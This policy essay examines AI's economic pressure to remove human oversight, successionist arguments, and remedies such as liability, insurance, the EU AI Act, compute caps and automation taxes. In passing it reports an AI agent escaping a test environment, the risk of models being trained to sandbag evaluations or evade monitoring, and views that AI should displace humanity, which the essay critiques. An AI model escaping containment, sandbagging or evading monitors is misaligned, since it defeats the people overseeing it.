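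Nozick also held that nobody may acquire something unowned if this leaves others worse off than they would have been had it stayed free for everyone to use. His example was the only water hole in a desert, whose owner may not charge whatever he likes. If AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, every sale could be voluntary. Under Nozick's condition the buyers would still not be entitled to everything they had bought, so even a strong defender of property rights would have grounds to object.

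Finally, this defence needs an owner whose freedom is at stake. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may in effect own themselves. If the cooling firm had no human shareholders, or could permanently ignore the ones it had, a government that closed it would not interfere with any person's liberty. Only the AI could then have a right to carry on, and only if it had interests of its own.

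### Future people and AI minds

The managers may say that the new plants are for people who have not been born yet. This can be a good reason. If the firm earned 5% a year, $15 million invested today would grow to about $172 million in 50 years and could do much more good then. In that case, people do gain, but later. The defence works if there is a real plan to pay out the money, with a date and somebody who has the power to collect it. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes mocked the kind of person for whom jam is always jam tomorrow and never jam today. If a firm always chooses another plant over a dividend, future people benefit no more than present ones do.

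A more serious possible justification is that AI minds would benefit. Carl Shulman and Bostrom argued in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that some AIs might get far more wellbeing than a person can from the same resources. They might need very little energy, live through weeks of experience in an hour, copy themselves using few resources, and feel more pleasure than any human brain could. If only total wellbeing mattered, it would seem to follow that such minds should get everything and people nothing.

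Shulman and Bostrom compared three ways to divide the world's resources: all to people, all to digital minds, or 99.99% to digital minds and 0.01% to people. For someone who cares only about total well-being, the third division is almost exactly as good as giving digital minds everything. It might also be nearly as good for people as keeping everything, because an economy full of digital minds could be so large. If it were a million times the size of today's, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times everything people have now. So even if AI minds matter enormously, that is rarely a reason to leave people with nothing.

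The cooling firm also may not make any AI happy. Nobody has established that today's AI systems have wellbeing. If future systems do, their lives could be bad, since firms may select AIs for productivity rather than happiness. Farmers have bred chickens that grow so fast that many can barely walk, because the birds' comfort doesn't affect the price. If AIs that suffer turned out to work harder or cost less to train, competition would favour building them.

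Keeping people in charge would not by itself prevent this. An AI that does what its owner wants will mostly serve the owner, and most people spend their money on themselves, their families and their friends. In 2019, only about 3% of a typical American household's spending went to gifts and charity. Many people who say they dislike the suffering of farm animals still eat meat. So an obedient AI will not necessarily do good, and anyone who cares about animals or AI minds has a reason to worry about an economy that serves only human wishes.

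That could be a reason to put wise and compassionate AIs in charge, as Bentham's Bulldog proposes, but it doesn't justify the cooling firm. He also worries that profit-maximising AIs with no moral aims might come to control most of the world's resources, which would happen if firms like this one spread. His argument depends on the AIs trying to find out what is good and then doing it, and an AI that exists to sell cooling units has no reason to do either.

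To use this defence honestly, the managers would need evidence that their AIs have lives worth living, and would have to explain why those lives required the former staff to get nothing. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found the method of training AI by reward, has argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves. If he is right, discovering that the firm's AIs were conscious would count against the firm, at least until it let them stop work.

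### Should people welcome a successor?

*Successionism* is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the main bearer of value. This goes further than handing decisions to AI. People could still flourish in a world that AI governs, but a successionist can accept a future with no people in it.

Carson's hosts in New York held views of this kind. The organiser, Daniel Faggella, studies the market for AI and wants developers to build what he calls a worthy successor. In a news report that the Center for Genetics and Society republished, he says this successor would be so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". At the New York meeting he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He thought people should consider letting AI carry the flame if it could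 take it much further and have kinds of experience that people can't imagine. He objected to tying "all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes".

Sutton puts more weight on the history of the universe. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that dust became stars, stars made planets, planets produced life, and life is now producing things that it designs. He considers this a great transition, seen from "the point of view of the universe", and thinks people should be proud of it. He said they can choose to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to see them as strangers and be horrified. He also warned against feeling entitled to a good future just because humans were here first. In an interview for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said that human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

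He also thinks succession is inevitable, either to AI or to people whom AI has enhanced. He gave Patel four reasons:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

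Patel accepted all four steps but replied that they allow a very wide range of futures. The Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both big changes, and a Russian who was tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know which kind was coming. The steps are also less certain than Sutton suggests. Without a world government, countries have nearly eliminated the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the most intelligent people in a country seldom run it.

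Even if succession were certain, that would not make it good. In *The future of AI*, Sutton moves quickly from claiming that AI is the universe's inevitable next step to concluding that people should embrace it with courage and pride. Death is also inevitable, but few people think this is a reason to hasten it. Palladium makes the related point that an unstoppable process does not need people's help.

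The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who made the phrase "the point of view of the universe" famous in the nineteenth century, used it to argue that one individual's good matters no more than another's. Taken that way, it supports giving weight to the interests of AIs, if they have any, and the same weight to the interests of people already alive. It does not support the idea that the universe prefers later stages to earlier ones.

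Vox answers the successionists by saying that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to themselves. This is a good reply to anyone who wants more intelligence or complexity for its own sake. It is weaker against Faggella, who can say that conscious AIs would be someone too. A better reply to him is that his own comparison doesn't require anyone to die, because one torch can light another and go on burning. If the universe has room for a vast number of happy AIs, it also has room for people, who need only a tiny share of it.

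Some successionists think that people who resist are prejudiced. According to Vox, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for not wanting digital minds to take over. Prejudice would mean giving an AI's interests less weight just because it is an AI. But someone who refuses to give up her home and her life to a happier stranger isn't prejudiced against strangers. Her claim doesn't depend on being the happiest person who could live there.

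In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) defend the stronger position that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and should consider a successor only if something like climate change or an incurable virus were about to wipe them out. That condition is sensible, because a successor would then take nothing from anyone. But the claim of absolute value is probably too strong, since it gives no guidance on how to weigh a minor human convenience against great suffering in another kind of mind. People also don't need that claim to object to being replaced.

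The practical objection is that nobody knows whether an AI would have experiences. A researcher from a major AI company told Vox that he would accept human extinction because the human spirit would live on in AI, which has learned from human writing. But a library also contains human writing, and it has no experiences. If people died out and their successors turned out to feel nothing, the result would be Bostrom's empty Disneyland, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Bengio told Jacobin that Page and Sutton were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that he thought this should be a crime.

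Successionists are right that humanity has always changed. Farming changed the shape of people's jaws, and people a million years from now may be very different whether or not they build AI. Parents also accept that their children will have values they find strange, but most still try to raise them to be honest and kind. Patel suggested doing the same with AI. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but said this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education.

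Sutton then added that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his other statements. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist. If change has to be voluntary, people must be able to refuse it, and according to Vox, the average person would find the successionists' plans repugnant. A few people might choose to have an AI heir instead of a child without wronging anybody, but they can't make that choice for everyone else.

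Faggella's standard would also rule out most of the successors that competition is likely to produce. He asks for a mind so wise that people would gladly trust it with the future of life. The cooling firm and its customers could take over a large part of the economy by selling to one another at a profit, without being wise or conscious.

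## What could keep people in the loop against the pressure?

The company that uses AI to pay its suppliers' invoices loses 60 cents each time a clerk reviews one. The review costs $3 and saves the company $2.40. It also saves the suppliers $3.60, but that saving doesn't appear in the company's accounts. Asking the managers to behave responsibly doesn't change these figures, and if they agreed, a rival that refused would have lower costs. A lasting measure has to close the 60-cent gap or stop the company from dropping the reviews because of it.

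### Making firms pay for the harm

The most direct way to close the gap is to make the company compensate its suppliers, though it need not pay them in full. A review prevents an error in 0.6% of cases. If the company bears a share *x* of the suppliers' $600 loss on top of its own $400, it gains by keeping the review when

0.006 × ($400 + *x* × $600) > $3.

The two sides are equal when the bracket is $500. The company then bears $100 of the suppliers' loss, or one sixth of it. If the company bears a larger share, review is worth its cost.

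Many suppliers won't go to court over $600, so the company may bear less than one sixth of the losses. If only one supplier in ten recovers its loss, the company bears a tenth and still drops the review. Courts could make up for the missing claims by awarding more than the loss. If one supplier in ten wins, damages of just over $1,000 would be enough to make the review worth keeping.

As the AI improves, the company has to bear a larger share of the suppliers' loss before it will keep the clerk. At an error rate of 0.8%, that share is three-eighths. If the company bears the whole loss, it drops the clerk only when society would want it to. No official has to know the error rate or decide when the clerk should go, which is a large advantage over a fixed rule.

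Much depends on whether a supplier has to prove that the company was careless. A negligence rule requires that proof, and the supplier would need the company's own records to provide it. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

Workers' compensation is fairly good evidence that firms respond to such costs. In the early twentieth century, American states began making employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that without this system, the rate of fatal workplace accidents would be at least a fifth higher.

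But courts can act only on harm that somebody notices and can trace to a firm, so liability misses many hidden security holes. Liability also gives firms a reason to prevent errors, whether or not they employ people to do it. If a second AI catches more errors than the clerk for five cents, even a company that bears the whole loss from errors will replace the clerk. That should satisfy people who want human review only for its results, but liability doesn't help those who want people to keep their authority.

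### What insurance adds

A company with few assets can ignore a debt that it could never pay. Governments address this problem among drivers by requiring insurance, and they could also require it of firms that let AI act without a person's approval.

Suppose an insurer covers the suppliers' losses. It expects to pay $6 per invoice without a review and $2.40 with the clerk's review, so it can charge $3.60 less for reviewed invoices. The company saves that $3.60 as well as its own $2.40, and keeps the clerk. An insurer also sees claims from many customers, so it can estimate error rates that a firm designing three bridges a year could not measure.

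The insurer has to find out whether the clerk reads the invoices, or it will give the same discount to a firm whose clerk approves them unread. Insurers did this kind of checking in the nineteenth century, when companies that insured steam boilers sent inspectors to examine them. Catalini and colleagues expect a similar business, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service", to grow up around AI. Sellers would promise a result and pay if the AI failed to deliver it, so firms that can measure and absorb the risk would have the advantage.

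Neither liability nor insurance works well for rare, enormous harms. Suppose an AI that runs a power network has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. Having engineers approve its riskiest actions would halve that chance and cost $2 million a year. To society, the approvals are worth

0.5 × 1/10,000 × $100 billion = $5 million a year.

The operator is worth $1 billion and can't lose more than that, so the approvals are worth $50,000 to it. An insurer that covers another $5 billion of damage would gain $250,000 from the approvals. Even together, the operator and the insurer have no financial reason to pay for them.

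Insurers also have no past AI disasters to base prices on. Thousands of their customers may use the same model, so one flaw could produce all the claims at once. Nuclear power had a similar problem. Private insurers would not cover the worst accidents, and in 1957 the United States limited how much operators would have to pay.

As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a smaller accident shows that a company risked a disaster it could never have paid for, a court should add damages for the disaster that didn't happen. The company would then pay some of the cost while it still can, but only if a smaller accident happens first.

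### Laws that require human oversight

A government can also require oversight directly. The European Union's AI Act does so for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and lending. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the provision on human oversight, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and overrule it. They also need a stop button or similar control that halts the system in a safe state.

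For most systems, this puts a person "on the loop", able to intervene, rather than "in the loop", approving each decision. Article 14 alone would allow an AI to refuse loans without approval if a competent person could watch it and reverse a refusal. The article requires approval only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two trained people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

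National authorities will enforce the duty. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the compliance site Agent Liability EU, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined €30 million. If dropping oversight saved that company €600,000 a year, a 2% yearly chance of the full fine would cancel the saving. But the company could avoid the fine more cheaply by paying someone to approve the AI's decisions without checking them.

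The Act tries to prevent this by requiring oversight to be "effective", which is hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that regulators have no clear standard for when oversight is effective, or for when an overseer understands a system well enough. Mitchell and colleagues add that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. Reviewers often miss errors even when they try to catch them, so a person could meet every condition on paper without making any difference.

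Nobody can say whether the duty works, because it doesn't apply yet. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) explains that the duty was to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for AI that serves as a safety component of other products. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* records that the two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on how providers manage quality, and were still working on the rest. Raposo, who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels only gave itself more time. Supporters presented the amendment as a way to protect Europe's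 competitiveness, so the pressure to remove oversight can affect the law as well as firms.

Some other laws require a human decision in a narrower set of cases:

- **Employment.** Under an EU directive on platform work, a person must take any decision to suspend or close the account of someone who works through an app, such as a delivery rider. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law.
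- **Medicine.** Since 2025, California has not let health insurers leave it to software to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must decide.
- **Weapons.** In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a joint position, with no inspections to support it.

The EU's data protection law is broader and restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. All of these rules apply at a specific moment, which makes them easier to enforce than a general duty to monitor. An inspector can ask who closed a rider's account and what that person read first. If one manager closed 300 accounts in an hour, they probably read little or nothing about each one.

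### When a rule protects a job

Schulman feared that regulators would end up protecting jobs, and gave the example of New York's subway conductors. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, has installed signals on some lines that let trains drive themselves. Nessen (2026) reports in *MTA should eliminate some jobs to prepare for budget woes, watchdog writes* that the conductor opens and closes the doors on those lines. The operator has few duties, one of which is to press a button every 20 seconds to show that they are alert.

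The Citizens Budget Commission, the watchdog in Nessen's title, estimates that cutting the operators on the two automated lines would save $36.5 million a year, and that moving the whole system to one-person crews would save $500 million. The president of the transport workers' union replied that the commission wanted to close "alleged deficits" at the expense of working people.

In 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill to require two people on most subway trains, which the union said would make them safer. Only two legislators voted against it, according to NYU Marron Institute's *Research on Subway Operators Influences New York Governor*. The institute's researchers then found that 94% of the more than 400 transit lines they studied around the world ran with one operator or none. Streetsblog's *Hochul Will Veto Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains* (2025)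 reports that one group of opponents compared the bill to requiring an attendant in every lift. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill that December.

Schulman's account needs a correction, because the union won over the legislature but Hochul vetoed the bill. Streetsblog notes that the MTA has run some trains with one person since 2005, and that the veto left that unchanged. Most conductors are protected by a contract. In My Hometown Today's *Hochul rejects union-backed $10M bill requiring two-person subway crews*, the union's local president says the contract forbids the MTA to extend one-person crews without the union's agreement.

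Legislators brought a version of the bill back in 2026. Several civic groups objected in Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Opposition* (2026) that the bill could waste much of the roughly $10 billion that the MTA's last two investment programmes set aside for modern signals. A saving per train doesn't include this cost. A rule that keeps a person in place also makes improving the machine less worthwhile.

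The same union and agency fought over another job, with a different result. In January 2026 the MTA decided to leave a station's token booth locked for a whole shift if the agent was ill or on holiday. The union and a disability rights group sued. *MTA loses bid to eliminate mandatory staffing of subway token booths* (Nessen, 2026) reports that a judge blocked the policy in September because it denied equal access to riders who have trouble walking or seeing.

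The booth's defenders could say who would be worse off without the agent, whereas the defenders of two-person crews make a general claim about safety, and most of the world's metros are evidence against it. That evidence puts the burden of proof on those who want to require two people, though it doesn't prove that every line in New York could manage with one. A legislature that is unsure could let such a requirement expire after five years unless the regulator finds that it prevents accidents. If the purpose is to protect conductors, the MTA could use part of the savings from smaller crews to guarantee them other work, instead of having passengers pay for a task that nobody needs.

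### Limits on what companies may build

The measures so far are meant to change how firms use existing AI. Aguirre would also limit what companies can build. Governments would first keep a standard account of the computing power used to train AI models and to run them. They would then set hard caps on both, through the law and security features in the chips, similar to those in phones. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the caps through the supply chain.

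Unlike liability, a cap on the computing power used to run AI could keep the machines slow, so the person would account for less of the delay and the firm would have less reason to remove that person. But computing power is only a rough measure of speed or ability. Researchers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computing, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap. A company might also divide a job among many small systems that each stay below the cap.

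Aguirre would add strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Companies that build more limited systems would get a safe harbour from it, which would make those systems cheaper to sell. This would steer developers towards tools but would not help the suppliers. An AI that only pays invoices is narrow, so it would probably qualify for the safe harbour. The suppliers would then have to prove carelessness again, and the company might well drop the clerk. Aguirre's rule addresses a danger other than everyday externalities, so a country that adopted it would still need ordinary liability that works.

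He cites limits on nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans as precedents. These limits show that governments can hold back a technology, but none of those technologies offered ordinary firms such large and immediate savings.

OpenAI's leaders made a related proposal on 30 November 2026. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can be relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

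The proposal needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores shortly before and invited others to use them to set common limits.

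Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own curve. But he thinks the measure has three drawbacks, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes:

1. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It misses the second, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, but scored 137 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability, against 149 for o3. The limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
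2. A company could change its training so that the score looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, and so avoid the limit at almost no cost.
3. A limit on the first stage would push companies to put more effort into the second, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measure the danger more directly, but they are probably harder for rivals to compare, and a company could train a model to do badly on them.

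The larger gap is enforcement. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to those that didn't. Without a penalty for breaking a promise, rivals face the same prisoner's dilemma as the two payroll companies, with more at stake. Competition law may also forbid companies from agreeing to hold back their products, in which case a government would have to approve the agreement. There is some evidence that a company will stop by itself. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost", and it gives that cost as its reason for wanting shared rules.

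A limit that everyone obeyed would keep AI at a level where people could still monitor it, but it would not require firms to keep a person in any particular loop. Even an AI well below the limit might run a whole company without people.

### Taxing automation

A tax can close the gap without a court case. If the company owed $3.60 for each unreviewed invoice, which is what the missing review costs its suppliers, it would keep the clerk. Any tax above 60 cents per invoice would also be enough to make it keep the clerk.

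The same reasoning applies to the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. When one of ten firms automates a task, it ignores $31.50 of the sales that the industry loses as a result. A tax of $31.50 per automated task would bring the firms back to the level of automation that is best for them as a group.

Both results depend on setting the tax at the right level and changing it as the AI's error rate changes. When the error rate falls to 0.25%, the harm to suppliers from skipping a review falls to 90 cents. If the tax stayed at $3.60, the company would keep paying for reviews that were no longer worth their cost to anyone. Liability adjusts automatically because the company pays only when something goes wrong.

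A tax authority also needs to define automation. It can't count the tasks that a spreadsheet has taken over, and a company that used software from the start has no replaced workers to count. A tax on unreviewed work is easier to define, but it encourages companies to pay somebody a few cents to click "approve" without reviewing the work.

No country has properly tried a general tax on automation. South Korea came closest in the late 2010s, when it reduced a tax deduction for firms that invest in automation, but this only made a subsidy smaller. Other governments could start by reducing their own tax advantages for automation. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. A firm that replaces a clerk with software therefore saves tax as well as wages. Bringing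 the two rates closer would reduce this artificial incentive to automate, and governments would not have to define what counts as a robot.

### Making review cheaper

Governments can also make the review cheaper. If the clerk's check cost less than $2.40, the company would keep it even without a law. A public register of suppliers' confirmed bank details might bring the cost down that far, because the clerk could look up the details in seconds instead of making a phone call.

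Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat oversight resources as public goods, including tools for observing what agents do, human-checked records of correct answers, a tamper-proof register of where information came from, and simulators in which people can practise. A single firm has little reason to pay for any of these if its rivals benefit too. The policy would need no inspectors, and firms would use the register because it saved them money.

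Aviation offers some encouragement. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and others, and anyone can study them. Flying has become far safer since then, though for many other reasons as well.

Whatever helps a person check an AI usually helps another AI check it too. A register that saves the clerk a phone call also lets software compare the bank details for a fraction of a cent, and a public collection of correct answers is also good training data for AI. So this kind of spending should make automated work more reliable, but it may speed up the removal of people. Simulators are the main exception because they make people better at checking, though even they don't give a firm a reason to ask anyone to check.

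### Acting alone and acting together

A country can introduce liability, compulsory insurance and oversight duties on its own, because it can apply them to everyone who does business there. A foreign payroll company would face the same courts as a local one. The local company is at a disadvantage only when it sells in countries that let its rivals skip human review. A country can also fund verification on its own, and rival countries may even benefit from it. A tax on automation is harder to keep up alone, because a firm can move its invoice processing abroad much more easily than it can move its customers.

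Caps on computing power need the agreement of the few countries that make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Those countries could impose a cap on others until somebody built a separate supply chain. Aguirre thinks international agreements will eventually be necessary but that countries can start on oversight and liability now. OpenAI's limits need every leading AI company to take part, including those in China, because a company that stayed out would gain from the others' restraint.

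Most of these constraints don't apply to armies. Armies don't buy insurance against losing a war, suppliers can't sue an enemy over a missile strike, and the EU's AI Act exempts military systems. The remaining option is agreements between states. Inspectors would struggle to verify a promise to keep people in charge, but they could at least count chips and data centres.
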